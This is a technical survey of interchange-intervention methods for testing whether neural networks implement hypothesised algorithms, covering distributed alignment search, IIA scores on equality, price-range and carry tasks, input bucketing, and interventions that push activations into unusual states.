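The task of comparing two pairs comes from psychology. In one version, an animal sees two identical objects and has to pick out another pair that match each other but differ from the first. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) reports that great apes succeed only after special training or long experience with language. The psychologist Gary Marcus had argued that standard neural networks couldn't learn even simple equality in a way that extends to new objects.

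Geiger and colleagues found that neural networks can learn to judge whether two objects are equal if each object is an arbitrary list of numbers, with no single number reserved for a property such as "red". They tested the networks only on objects that had never appeared in training. Accuracy on single pairs became almost perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 examples. A network trained only on single pairs could also compare two pairs without further training.

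They also wrote out weights that solve the single-pair task. For objects a and b with two numbers each, four hidden neurons compute a₁ − b₁, a₂ − b₂, b₁ − a₁ and b₂ − a₂, and negative results become zero. If a is (0.7, 0.3) and b is (0.2, 0.9), the neurons hold 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.6, which add up to 1.1. The total is zero only if the objects are identical. The four neurons encode equality only as a group, so the group would make a perfect intervention site, although a trained network may not encode equality as neatly.

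### Rotating before the swap

A neuron in a trained network often responds to several variables at once. The distributed interchange, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, can separate these variables. The experimenter rotates the hidden vectors from the base and source runs, replaces some coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector, and rotates the result back before the network continues.

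Their example is another small network for logical AND. With True as 1 and False as 0, it computes:

- h1 = 0.94 × first input − 0.34 × second input
- h2 = 0.34 × first input + 0.94 × second input

The network's weights rotate the input, viewed as a point on a plane, anticlockwise by 20°. The network outputs True if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. The four possible totals are 1.88, 1.28, 0.60 and 0, so its output is always correct.

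Suppose the base is (False, True), the source is (True, True), and the experimenter swaps the variable for the first input. The algorithm predicts True.

| Step | Whole-neuron swap | Distributed interchange |
|---|---|---|
| Base vector | (−0.34, 0.94) | (−0.34, 0.94) |
| Source vector | (0.60, 1.28) | (0.60, 1.28) |
| Rotate both clockwise by 20° | not done | (0, 1) and (1, 1) |
| Replace the base's first coordinate | (0.60, 0.94) | (1, 1) |
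| Rotate back | not done | (0.60, 1.28) |
| Total and answer | 1.54, False | 1.88, True |

The whole-neuron swap fails because the first input affects both neurons, so the variable is spread across them. When that input is True, it should add 0.34 to h2, but the swap leaves h2 at its base value, computed with that input False. Over all 32 single swaps, IIA is 93.75% with whole neurons and 100% with the rotated coordinates.

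For a single direction r of length 1, the operation reduces to one line, in which the dot stands for the dot product:

new vector = base vector + r × (r · source vector − r · base vector)

Here r is (0.94, 0.34). The product is 1 for the source and 0 for the base, so the experimenter adds r to the base vector and gets (0.60, 1.28) again.

We can read the right rotation off the weights in this example, but in a larger network, distributed alignment search (DAS) has to learn it. DAS starts from a random rotation, runs many swaps, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to bring the outputs closer to the counterfactual labels. The network's weights stay fixed.

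### A network trained on pairs of pairs

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a three-layer network that had learned to compare two pairs of objects. The network answered every example correctly, including ones with new objects. The researchers tested three hypotheses about its intermediate variables: that it records whether each pair matches, whether the first pair matches, or only the identity of the first object.

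Each cell in the table gives the IIA at layers 1, 2 and 3. The learned scores come from a network with 16 neurons per layer and sites of 8 directions per variable.

| Site | Both equalities | First equality only | First object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 100%, 57%, 50% | 90%, 56%, 50% | 52%, 53%, 51% |
| Whole neurons closest to the learned directions | 73%, 56%, 48% | 60%, 50%, 49% | 46%, 47%, 48% |
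| Best group of adjacent neurons | 60%, 56%, 52% | 64%, 64%, 57% | 50%, 51%, 54% |

A site with no effect would score about 50%. At layer 1, learned directions support the two-equality algorithm perfectly, but a researcher who tested only adjacent neurons would probably have rejected it. The scores fall sharply at layer 2, presumably because the network has already begun to combine the two comparisons.

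Some group of whole neurons might still work, because the search covered only 32 groups of adjacent neurons, and there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. The search missed better groups, since the neurons closest to the learned directions scored 73%, compared with 60% for the search. The adjacent-neuron scores may also contain a mistake, because the paper prints the same nine numbers for its BERT experiment.

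DAS can miss good sites too. With 8 directions, the first equality scored 90% when tested alone, but both equalities together scored 100%. If the two tests used the same network, the directions the second search found for the first equality would also have scored close to 100% in the first test.

A perfect score doesn't show whether the site holds the result of a comparison or just the two objects compared. BERT's site for a relation between words had turned out to hold the words themselves. Geiger and colleagues ran the same check here by searching for the first object within the directions for the first equality. IIA was only 51%, which suggests that the site holds the result. The size of the site also suggests this, because the two-equality algorithm still scored 97% with only two directions per variable, and two numbers leave little room for two objects of four numbers each.

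Like the BERT scores, these are the best of three runs on the swaps used for learning. As a control, the researchers ran DAS on untrained networks. It couldn't raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far wider than the input.

Chang and colleagues later found accurate sites for this task without learning a rotation. Their method, PLOT, compares the effect of swapping each neuron with the effect of swapping each variable in the algorithm, then combines the neurons that match best. It also adjusts how far each neuron moves towards its source value, rather than always replacing the value completely as an ordinary swap does. Still, a researcher may not need a full rotation if the search for neurons is good enough.

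### Adding three numbers in a trained model

The three-digit adder that Geiger and colleagues presented in 2021 was not a trained model. They call it a "simple motivating example", and its results show how the method works, not how networks learn to add.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small until it could add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, without error. They tested seven algorithms, each with one intermediate variable: X, Y, Z, one of the three pairwise sums, or the total. At each layer, they used DAS to search for the variable in a 256-dimensional subspace of all the token vectors taken together.

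Up to layer 4, the researchers could swap X, Y and Z separately, so the model hadn't yet combined them. By layer 11, only the total was left. Between those layers, Z and the sum X + Y fitted better than the other partial results, but neither fitted perfectly. X + Y probably fitted better because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at Y it has access to X but not Z.

The total scored 100% at every layer, but this score is easy to reach. If the variable is the total, the algorithm predicts the source's answer after every swap, so any site that carries everything relevant to the answer will score 100%, whether or not the model has added anything yet. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model.

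The test for X + Y has a milder version of the same problem. A site that stored X and Y as separate values would pass every swap for their sum. To show that the model has added them, a researcher also needs evidence that X and Y can no longer be swapped independently at that site.

### Alpaca and the price range

The first large model studied this way was Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion weights that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) tested whether Alpaca could say yes if an item's cost was between two given prices and no otherwise. With bounds of $1.30 and $8.55, for instance, the answer is yes for $3.50 and no for $9.50. Alpaca answered 85% of these questions correctly without any training on the task.

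The researchers compared four algorithms, all of which would always give the right answer:

- Lower check: one variable records whether the amount is above the lower bound, and the final step does the rest.
- Both checks: one variable records the lower check and another the upper check, and the answer is yes if both are true.
- Midpoint: the variable is the midpoint of the range, and the answer is yes if the amount is no more than half the range's width away from it.
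- Range: the variable holds the two bounds together, and the final step compares the amount with them.

The experiments used Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that learns how many directions to swap as well as which ones. At first, it swaps each direction partly, by a weight between 0 and 1. Training then pushes the weights toward 0 or 1 until each direction is swapped either fully or not at all. In the successful runs, a variable needed 5% to 10% of the vector, or roughly 200 to 400 of its 4,096 directions.

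| Algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower check | 90% | about 50% |
| Both checks | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint | 70% | about 60% |
| Range | 72% | about 60% |

The scores for the first two algorithms matched or slightly exceeded Alpaca's own accuracy and were well above their baselines. The two algorithms are compatible, because a model that performs both checks also performs the lower one. The best early site was at layer 10, shortly after the amount, and the same information appeared later at the final token. Each swap used only one source, so the study didn't test what happens when the two checks come from different prompts.

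The researchers rejected the midpoint and range algorithms, which beat their baselines by only 10 and 12 points. This conclusion is sound for the sites they tested, but it may not hold for the whole model. Both variables depend only on the bounds, which come before the amount in the prompt. The search started at the amount, apart from one earlier control token, so Alpaca could have stored a midpoint or a range at earlier tokens that they didn't test.

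### Controls and transfer tests on Alpaca

Boundless DAS learns a rotation with 16.8 million parameters, so it might succeed by exploiting accidental patterns in the network. To check, the researchers applied it to an untrained copy of LLaMA, which got almost every question wrong. IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token, and the top of that range is about what a model would score by always giving the most common answer (66%). The two rejected algorithms scored only slightly higher.

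The directions from the untrained model dropped to 0% in every transfer test, while Alpaca's held up well:

| What changed after the directions were learned | Alpaca's accuracy | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| The range, from $5.49–$8.49 to $2.51–$5.51 | 95% | 95% |
| Irrelevant text before the instruction | 84% | 83% |
| The answers, from yes and no to True and False | 84% | 83% |

The first row concerns the lower check, and the other two concern both checks. The third row shows that the site holds more than a tendency to output "yes". IIA fell in the last few layers at the final token, where the model is probably already determining its wording.

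On 1,000 examples that Alpaca had answered incorrectly, IIA was still 71%, and the researchers suggest that the model uses the same mechanism there and narrowly misses the right answer. This result is also weaker than it looks, because they compare the 71% with an accuracy of zero, which is the wrong baseline when there are only two answers. If the right answer is no, Alpaca says yes, and the swap should change the answer to yes, then a swap that has no effect still counts as a success. About half of the swaps should change the answer, so swaps with no effect would score about 50%.

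### Looking for the carry

The arithmetic task in *MIB* tests for a carry in two-digit addition. For example, if the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

Mueller and colleagues tested five kinds of site at two tokens in every layer. The table gives the average IIA across layers, with the best layer in brackets. A site with no effect would score about 25%.

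| Site | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 29% (35%) | 35% (45%) |
| Selected neurons | 33% (43%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected principal components | 32% (44%) | 37% (56%) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 32% (44%) | 38% (55%) |
| Directions learned by DAS | 31% (35%) | 54% (65%) |

Principal components are the directions along which a model's activations vary most. The researchers describe Gemma's results as chance and Llama's as faint signs of success. They suspect the difference comes from how the models tokenize numbers, since Llama encodes a two-digit number as one token and Gemma splits it into digits.

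Even the faint signs in Llama probably don't come from a carry. Half of the test pairs are designed to change the carry, and in these pairs the base and source have the same tens digits, so the source's answer already contains the digit that the carry should produce.

| What the site carries | Base 17 + 75, source 11 + 71 | Base 17 + 25, source 30 + 47 |
|---|---|---|
| The carry | 82 | 32 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 82 | 72 |
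| The finished answer | 82 | 77 |
| Nothing the network uses | 92 | 42 |

Only the second pair can distinguish a carry from a finished answer. On pairs like the first, Llama appeared to have a carry at the last token in its middle layers. With random sources, the researchers report "a total failure" and conclude that the site probably holds the tens digit of the answer. The highest score in the table, 65%, is therefore poor evidence for a carry.

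*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits in language models for the units, tens and hundreds digits. The researchers replaced one digit's circuit activity with activity from another problem, choosing cases in which the change should create a carry. They ran 200 cases for carries into the tens and 200 for carries into the hundreds. In one example, the answer would be 628 with the carry into the hundreds and 528 without it. In both sets, the answer without the carry gained the most probability, so the swap didn't make the next digit change as it would in written addition.

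### A carry in written working

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) looked for the carry in Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, while the model wrote out its working. Dalton compared an early stage of instruction training with the finished model. Linear probes could partly recover a column's incoming carry from the activations. At the end of the prompt, they were right 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value.

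Dalton then trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems. He chose pairs in which the carry into one column differed and the swap should change only that column's digit. A site with no effect therefore scores 0%, whereas in many tests it can score higher.

| Result on 64 new pairs | Early stage | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact predicted answer (IIA) | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
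| All other digits stayed the same | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The percentages in the first row correspond to one success and eight successes. The learned site took up about half of the vector's 4,096 directions, which is plenty for a single yes-or-no variable. At layer 27, Dalton also replaced the full vectors of the eight tokens before the column's calculation, but this never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs.

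Dalton doesn't conclude that the carry has no causal role. The model might spread it over more tokens and layers, or store it in a form that a rotation can't separate. The search might also have failed, or the model might not add by carrying at all. In addition, the model has usually written out the previous column by the time it reaches the next one. It can attend to that text, so changing the vectors at a few tokens may leave the original carry available elsewhere.

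The result was much clearer for a small recurrent network that Chang and colleagues trained to add four-bit binary numbers. PLOT found accurate sites for the network's carries without learning a rotation, and principal components worked better than individual neurons. Carries may be easier to isolate in a recurrent network than in a transformer because a recurrent network passes information from one step to the next through a single hidden vector.

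### What depended on the kind of site

The next table compares the best scores for the algorithm with both equalities, the algorithm with both price checks, and the carry. The baseline is the score for a site with no effect, except for Alpaca, where it comes from random directions.

| Network and variables | Baseline | Whole neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained network, both equalities | about 50% | 73% | 100% |
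| Alpaca, both price checks | about 50% | not tested | 86% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, carry | about 25% | 58% | 65% |
| Gemma-2 2B, carry | about 25% | 43% | 35% |
| Olmo 3 7B, carry | 0% | not tested | 12.5% |

The kind of site changed the outcome only for the equality network, where using learned directions turned a probable rejection into a perfect match. No kind of site gave convincing evidence of the carry in any of the three language models. The carry is a yes-or-no variable, like an equality or a price check, so the number of possible values can't explain the difference.

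The comparison between neurons and learned directions in Gemma isn't quite fair, because DAS could use only 16 directions for the carry, while the other method could select any number of neurons. Each neuron is itself a direction, so DAS can reproduce any choice of 16 neurons exactly. The neurons' eight-point advantage must therefore come from the size of the site or the quality of the search, rather than from neurons being better units.

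## Reading an intermediate score

Many of the scores reported so far are well above their baselines but well short of 100%. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a hypothesis that passes 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. The percentage alone isn't enough to tell. Testing more swaps would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't make the score easier to interpret.

### Four ways to score about 78%

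At least four situations can produce a score like this:

- The failures are spread evenly over all pairs. A network gives the same result every time for the same swap, so "noise" here means failures with no pattern that anyone can find.
- The hypothesis is true of some inputs, and the network handles the rest in another way.
- The site carries only part of the variable.
- The site carries a different variable that usually has the same value.

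To tell these apart, an experimenter can sort the inputs into groups and score swaps within each group separately from swaps between groups. If the first group contains a share p of the inputs, then:

IIA = p² × score within group 1 + (1 − p)² × score within group 2 + 2p(1 − p) × score between groups

The table gives an example of each situation. Three of the examples use the MoNLI task, where the hypothesis is that the site carries lexrel, the relation between two words. The example with a partial variable uses a logic task whose answer is (o1 AND o2) OR o3, where o1, o2 and o3 are each true half the time. The hypothesis there is that the site carries the whole answer.

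| What happens at the site | Group 1 | Within group 1 | Within group 2 | Between groups | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures have no pattern | Any | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| It carries lexrel for three quarters of inputs, and other swaps succeed half of the time by luck | Those inputs | 100% | 50% | 50% | 78% |
| It carries only o3 | "o1 AND o2" is false (three quarters of inputs) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 81% |
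| It carries the finished answer instead of lexrel | No "not" (seven eighths of inputs) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 78% |

The last two rows have similar patterns, but the experimenter can tell them apart by testing the rival variable directly. A site that carries the finished answer would score 100% if the experimenter replaced lexrel with the answer in the algorithm, and a site that carries o3 would score 100% in a test for o3.

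A site with no effect can produce the same pattern. If an experimenter sorts MoNLI examples by lexrel, such a site scores 100% within each group and 0% between groups. A high score within a group is therefore evidence only if the group contains impactful pairs.

The score also depends on the mix of inputs. If "o1 AND o2" were true for half of the inputs instead of a quarter, the site that carries o3 would score 75% instead of 81%. Asiaee therefore recommends reporting results for several distributions of swaps.

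### Letting the swaps define the groups

In these examples, the right groups are known in advance. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, published in May 2026, describes a way to find them from the swaps themselves:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a site for the variable, for instance with DAS.
3. Build the same kind of graph as in the early language inference studies, with an edge wherever swaps in both directions agree with the algorithm. The paper calls it an interchangeability graph.
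4. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs have an edge. Remove it and repeat, leaving the remaining inputs as a final group.
5. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The early studies required every pair in a group to agree. With the 98% threshold, up to 99 of the 4,950 pairs in a group of 100 inputs can fail. The search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most edges, repeatedly adds the input that keeps the proportion of agreeing pairs highest, and returns the largest group it finds.

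The classifier can use labels a person supplies, such as whether o1 is true, or the network's own activations, expressed as sparse autoencoder features. If it classifies new inputs accurately, the groups reflect more than accidents of the sample. Its most heavily weighted features may also suggest what the inputs in each group have in common.

### Recovering a hidden variable

The researchers tried the method on GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned on the logic task. Each input has six tokens. The variable o1 is true if the third and fifth tokens differ, o2 if the first and sixth differ, and o3 if the second and fourth match. The network answered 99.7% of test examples correctly.

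The first algorithm tested had only one variable, the final answer. DAS found a site for it with nearly perfect IIA at the end of the prompt, and another with an IIA of about 0.78 at an earlier token in layer 7. A site with no effect would score about 0.53, so the earlier site clearly carried some relevant information.

Bucketing split the inputs mainly by whether "o1 AND o2" was true. When "o1 AND o2" is false, the answer is o3, so a site that carries only o3 passes every swap within that group. Such a site would score 0.81 overall, close to the observed 0.78.

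The paper reports high scores within both groups, but only one of these scores is informative. When "o1 AND o2" is true, the answer is always True, so no swap within that group should change it, and even a site with no effect would score high. In the other group, the answer should change in about half of the swaps, so a site with no effect would score only about 50%.

The researchers then added a variable o4, defined as "o1 AND o2", to the algorithm. Using DAS, they found a nearly perfect site for o4 and a weaker one at an earlier token in layer 5. Bucketing the weaker site gave two more groups, and in one of them o1 was always false. That group's high score is weak evidence by itself, because o4 is also false whenever o1 is, so no swap should change the answer. Better evidence comes from a separate search, in which the researchers used DAS to look for each variable directly and found o3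 at the site from the first round and o1 at the site from the second.

These results also help distinguish the original formula from (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3), which gives the same outputs but never uses "o1 AND o2" as an intermediate step. The nearly perfect site for o4 is evidence for the original formula.

The paper describes this as recovering the algorithm from scratch, which slightly overstates the result, because the researchers already knew o1, o2 and o3 and could check which of them separated the groups. In an unfamiliar task, someone would have to look through the inputs in each group and guess what they share.

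### Lists of names and languages of cities

The second experiment follows up a result from Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), who studied in *Mixing Mechanisms* how language models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". The usual hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the clause about pie, here the second, and retrieves the name at that position. With 20 clauses, swaps supported this for questions about clauses at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle the position accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers.

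*Bucketing the Good Apples* tested the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B on lists of ten clauses, such as "John fills a cup with beer". It swapped the whole layer 15 vector at the last token between every pair in a set of 512 prompts. Only 24% of pairs agreed in both directions. The main group consisted mostly of questions about the first three clauses and the last one, so the search revealed the weakness in the middle of the list without a plot of results by position.

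| How the researchers assigned new prompts to the main group | IIA within the group | Pairs that agreed in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| By position: clauses 1, 2, 3 and 10 | 90% | 81% |
| By a classifier using sparse autoencoder features | 98% | 97% |

If there are equal numbers of questions about each clause, the base and source will be about the same position a quarter of the time, so a site with no effect would score about 25% in the group defined by position. The 90% is therefore strong evidence that the site carries the position for these questions. The classifier did better, though part of its advantage could come from admitting fewer inputs. Comparing the two rules properly requires the size of each group as well as its score.

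The third experiment tested Llama-3.1 8B on *RAVEL*'s questions about cities. To find directions for a city's language, the researchers trained the version of DAS that learns from both the Cause and Iso tests. On new data, IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs agreed in both directions. Bucketing produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. A classifier reproduced the groups with 90% accuracy.

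The paper concludes that the directions don't represent language in general but do separate a few major languages. The scores don't establish the second claim. Swaps between two English-speaking cities, or between two Spanish-speaking ones, shouldn't change the answer, so a site with no effect would pass all of these tests. Evidence that the site distinguishes English from Spanish would have to come from swaps between the two groups that change the answer, and the paper reports that swaps between languages mostly fail.

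The paper states two limitations. The method can't interpret a network without a task and a candidate algorithm to start from. The experiments mostly involve a single variable, and when several variables interact, small errors may add up until no large group passes.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

If a hypothesis holds for only some inputs, a second algorithm may explain others. Pîslar and colleagues formalise this as a combined causal model, which divides the inputs into groups and assigns an algorithm to each. To add X, Y and Z, for example, the combined model might add X and Y first if X is at most 3, Y and Z first if X is 4 to 6, and all three at once otherwise. For each input, the variables of the unused algorithms take a null value.

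Pîslar and colleagues assign inputs that no algorithm explains to the trivial model, which specifies no intermediate steps. They call the share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms the strength of the hypothesis and measure its faithfulness by IIA. Increasing strength can reduce faithfulness. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but explains nothing, while assigning every input to one of the other algorithms gives a strong hypothesis that may often be wrong.

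To find the groups, the researchers first run every swap for each algorithm. They then set a minimum IIA and build a group of inputs for each algorithm. They add inputs one at a time, starting with those that succeed in the most swaps, as long as the group's IIA stays above the minimum. They assign the largest group to its algorithm and continue the search on the remaining inputs.

The test case was layer 7 of a GPT-2 Small model trained to add three numbers. When the minimum IIA was set at 90% or higher, combinations of algorithms covered more of the 1,000 inputs than any single algorithm did. When it was set at 80%, combining algorithms made no difference.

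The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. In layer 10, no single algorithm in the reported comparisons covered more than 50% of the inputs with perfect faithfulness. One combination of algorithms covered 75%, and another covered 88%. When the required faithfulness was only 80%, single algorithms covered all the inputs.

The logic results are less impressive than they look, because every variable in this task has two equally common values. Even if intervening at a site has no effect, the 32 inputs on which a variable is true form a perfectly consistent group, since swaps among them should change nothing, and this group alone gives 50% coverage. A second variable can then divide the remaining 32 inputs in half, and assigning one half to its algorithm brings the total to 75%. The 88% is harder to explain this way if each algorithm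 gets only one such group. In the addition task, a group with the same X or the same X + Y contains at most 10% of the inputs, so high coverage there would be much stronger evidence.

The reported faithfulness also leaves out swaps between inputs assigned to different algorithms. If one algorithm covers half of the inputs and another covers a quarter, only 31% of all ordered pairs count towards either score.

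### Can a chosen subset rescue any hypothesis?

A researcher can make almost any hypothesis look good by discarding the inputs on which it fails. This is the main objection to the early clique searches, and it applies here too. A set of 512 prompts has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible subsets, so the search has many chances to find one that fits the hypothesis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that finding a false explanation that fits becomes more likely as the set of possible explanations grows larger and more complex. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. For bucketing, random directions in the trained network may be a more practical control, because an untrained network would answer few questions correctly.

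The best reply is to predict results for inputs that were not used in the search. The position rule for Gemma does this by specifying which new prompts should succeed before anyone runs the swaps.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested a combined model that adds up three influences on the answer instead of dividing the inputs into groups. The influences are the clause's position, the word in the question, and a direct pointer to the answer. The team fitted the weights on 70% of their data and compared predicted and actual probabilities on held-out data. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the combined model averaged 0.95. The position hypothesis alone averaged 0.44, which is worse than giving every clause the same probability (0.50). Much of the improvement came from letting the position be imprecise. A model with only a blurred position scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word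 in the clause the question asked for.

Other evidence suggests that models handle inputs to the same task in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits, the parts of a model that are enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found for questions about the first item in a list recovered 93% of the model's normal preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Of 136 pairs of task variants, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other's variant. Rai and colleagues treat the groups their method finds as hypotheses that still need testing, and it is sensible to treat buckets the same way.

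Held-out prediction rules out accidental groups, but it doesn't show that the site matters. For example, a classifier can easily learn which cities are English-speaking, but swaps between those cities shouldn't change the network's output, so new ones will succeed even if the site has no effect on it. Held-out prediction therefore fully answers the objection only when the new swaps include many that should change the output, as they do for the position rule.

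A rule that works on new prompts of the same kind may still fail on different text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted about 10,000 tokens of filler between the clauses, the position signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first clause. A rule learned from short lists would probably fail there, because it predicts that the second and third clauses will behave like the first.

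## What a high score does not establish

When a site scores close to 100% on new inputs and many of the swaps should change the answer, we can rule out most of the accidents that make mid-range scores hard to interpret. But the network's intermediate steps may still differ from the algorithm's, and the swaps may have put the network in states it never normally reaches. The algorithm may also come from the alignment rather than the network, or a different algorithm may score just as well.

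### Right outputs from the wrong intermediate values

IIA compares the two models only at their outputs, so it can miss a mistake in an intermediate step. Méloux and colleagues gave an example in 2026. A system takes a number x, doubles it to get m, and adds 3. The proposed algorithm triples x to get m, then multiplies m by two thirds and adds 3. Both output 2x + 3. If x is 1 in the base and 4 in the source, the source's m is 8 in the system and 12 in the algorithm, but swapping it into the base run gives 11 in both. The outputs also match for every other swap, so IIA is perfect even though the algorithm computes m incorrectly.

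If m is set to 6 by hand, the system outputs 9 and the algorithm outputs 7, so the two differ. However, this test assumes that a 6 in the system means a 6 in the algorithm. The rule Geiger and colleagues set out in 2025 instead matches values that arise from the same input. The system's 8 then stands for the algorithm's 12, and the two models agree completely. That seems reasonable for a neural network, whose activations have no natural units, because the "wrong" algorithm is the right one with a variable on a different scale. The difference matters more when the variable is supposed to match something measurable, such as a voltage.

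The example is one of six controlled tests in a benchmark of more than thirty measures. The benchmark also has ten simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas, a microprocessor and a small transformer compiled from a program. In each controlled test, the researchers scored a valid explanation and a broken one 100 times and checked whether the scores differed. The IIA scores differed in two of the six tests. The last column below shows what the 2022 formula implies for swaps between ordinary inputs if variables outside the algorithm keep their usual values.

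| Error in the explanation | Did IIA reveal it in the benchmark? | Should ordinary swaps reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that scales the output | No | No |
| It omits two variables that form a hidden route to the output | No | No |
| An intermediate variable has the wrong values, corrected later | No | No |
| It says the effect passes through a variable that has no influence | Yes | Yes |
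| It is wrong only for values that no input produces | Yes | No |
| It ignores the influence of an intermediate variable | No | Yes |

The last two rows don't match. In the sixth test, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and outputs 1.5m + 0.5, while the algorithm outputs 3x + 2 directly from x. Copying m from a run with x = 2 into a run with x = 1 changes the system's output from 5 to 8, but the algorithm's stays at 5. An ordinary interchange test would catch this error. The benchmark probably draws or applies its swaps differently, so "two out of six" may reflect that implementation more than the method. The objection doesn't depend on this, since the first three errors go undetected either way.

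Méloux and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the causal abstraction error. It sets one or more variables to chosen values, using a handwritten translation between the system's values and the algorithm's, and averages the disagreement between the two. It also disturbs the variables the algorithm leaves out, and these disturbances should have no effect. The measure detected all six errors, but it missed the first two when the disturbances were left out. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems. The evidence for the disturbance test comes mainly from the controlled examples, because only two of the ten simulated systems had omitted variables to disturb.

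Nobody has the handwritten translation for a trained network, but swaps can still test some of the intermediate steps. If P feeds into Q, a recursive interchange can check whether a changed P produces a Q with the right effect on the answer. A multi-source swap can also check whether the activations outside the alignment matter, by taking them from another input. Neither would reveal the hidden route in the second test, because that route becomes active only when something disturbs the two omitted variables.

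However, in the fifth test, disturbing them sometimes pushed the system into states that no input produces, which raised the error of the correct explanation.

### States that no input produces

Swaps can push activations outside their ordinary region even without added noise. Suppose a layer has two neurons and all its ordinary activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The source gives (1, 0) and the base gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the source into the base produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the origin. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that some swap will produce an activation outside the ordinary region unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates.

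They also measured the effect in trained networks for three kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping directions found by Boundless DAS. In all three cases, the altered activations differed from ordinary ones more than ordinary activations differed from each other.

A swap that produces an unusual vector is often harmless. The next layer's weights may cancel the unusual part, so the rest of the network computes what it would have without it. Or a later step may use only the sign of a number, so a swap that changes the number from 5 to 2 doesn't change the network's answer, even if it puts the network in a state it has never been in.

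Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim. A change that the weights cancel can't affect a claim about the layer's output, but it can affect a claim about how much one neuron contributed to that output, because the individual contributions change even though their sum doesn't.

Grant and colleagues use a small network to illustrate the harmful case. It takes four activations, a to d, and computes three units, with negative values becoming zero:

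- Unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- Unit 2 = b − 0.5
- Unit 3 = a + b − c − d

The network outputs A if the units sum to more than zero, and B otherwise. The first four rows of the table list its ordinary states.

| Activations (a, b, c, d) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
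| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5): third row plus the average difference between A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (1, 1, 1, 0): second row with a copied from the first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | A |

In the fifth row, the intervention changes the answer from B to A, as a researcher would hope, but only through unit 3, which is never active in an ordinary run. The same intervention on the fourth row works through unit 1, so it isn't misleading for every input. The last row shows that an interchange intervention can activate unit 3 as well, although here the answer would be A without it.

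An unusual state can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, to the network, and its score rises with a number that the context supplies. With their weights, an ordinary run gives C only if that number is above 1.25. After the intervention in the fifth row, the threshold falls to 0.75. If the number were below 0.75 in every test prompt, the intervention would look flawless.

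Swaps often separate rival algorithms by combining values that don't normally occur together, so avoiding unusual states altogether would defeat their purpose. It is more useful to compare the altered vector with the vector from an ordinary input that has the same variable values. For example, if an experimenter copies a partial sum of 9 into an adding network's run on (1, 2, 3), the altered vector should resemble the one from an ordinary run on (4, 5, 3).

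Grant and colleagues use this comparison as a training penalty. They average the activations from ordinary inputs that have the intended values, then penalize swaps that produce activations far from that average. In the Alpaca price-range experiment, a small penalty brought swapped activations closer to ordinary ones without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was 99.7% with ordinary DAS and 99.9% with the penalty, so IIA alone would not have shown the larger distance.

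When the researchers learned directions on one group of classes and tested them on another, directions learned with the penalty scored higher. Across 30 results, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes. This is encouraging, but the task was small and artificial, and Grant and colleagues caution that reducing the distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

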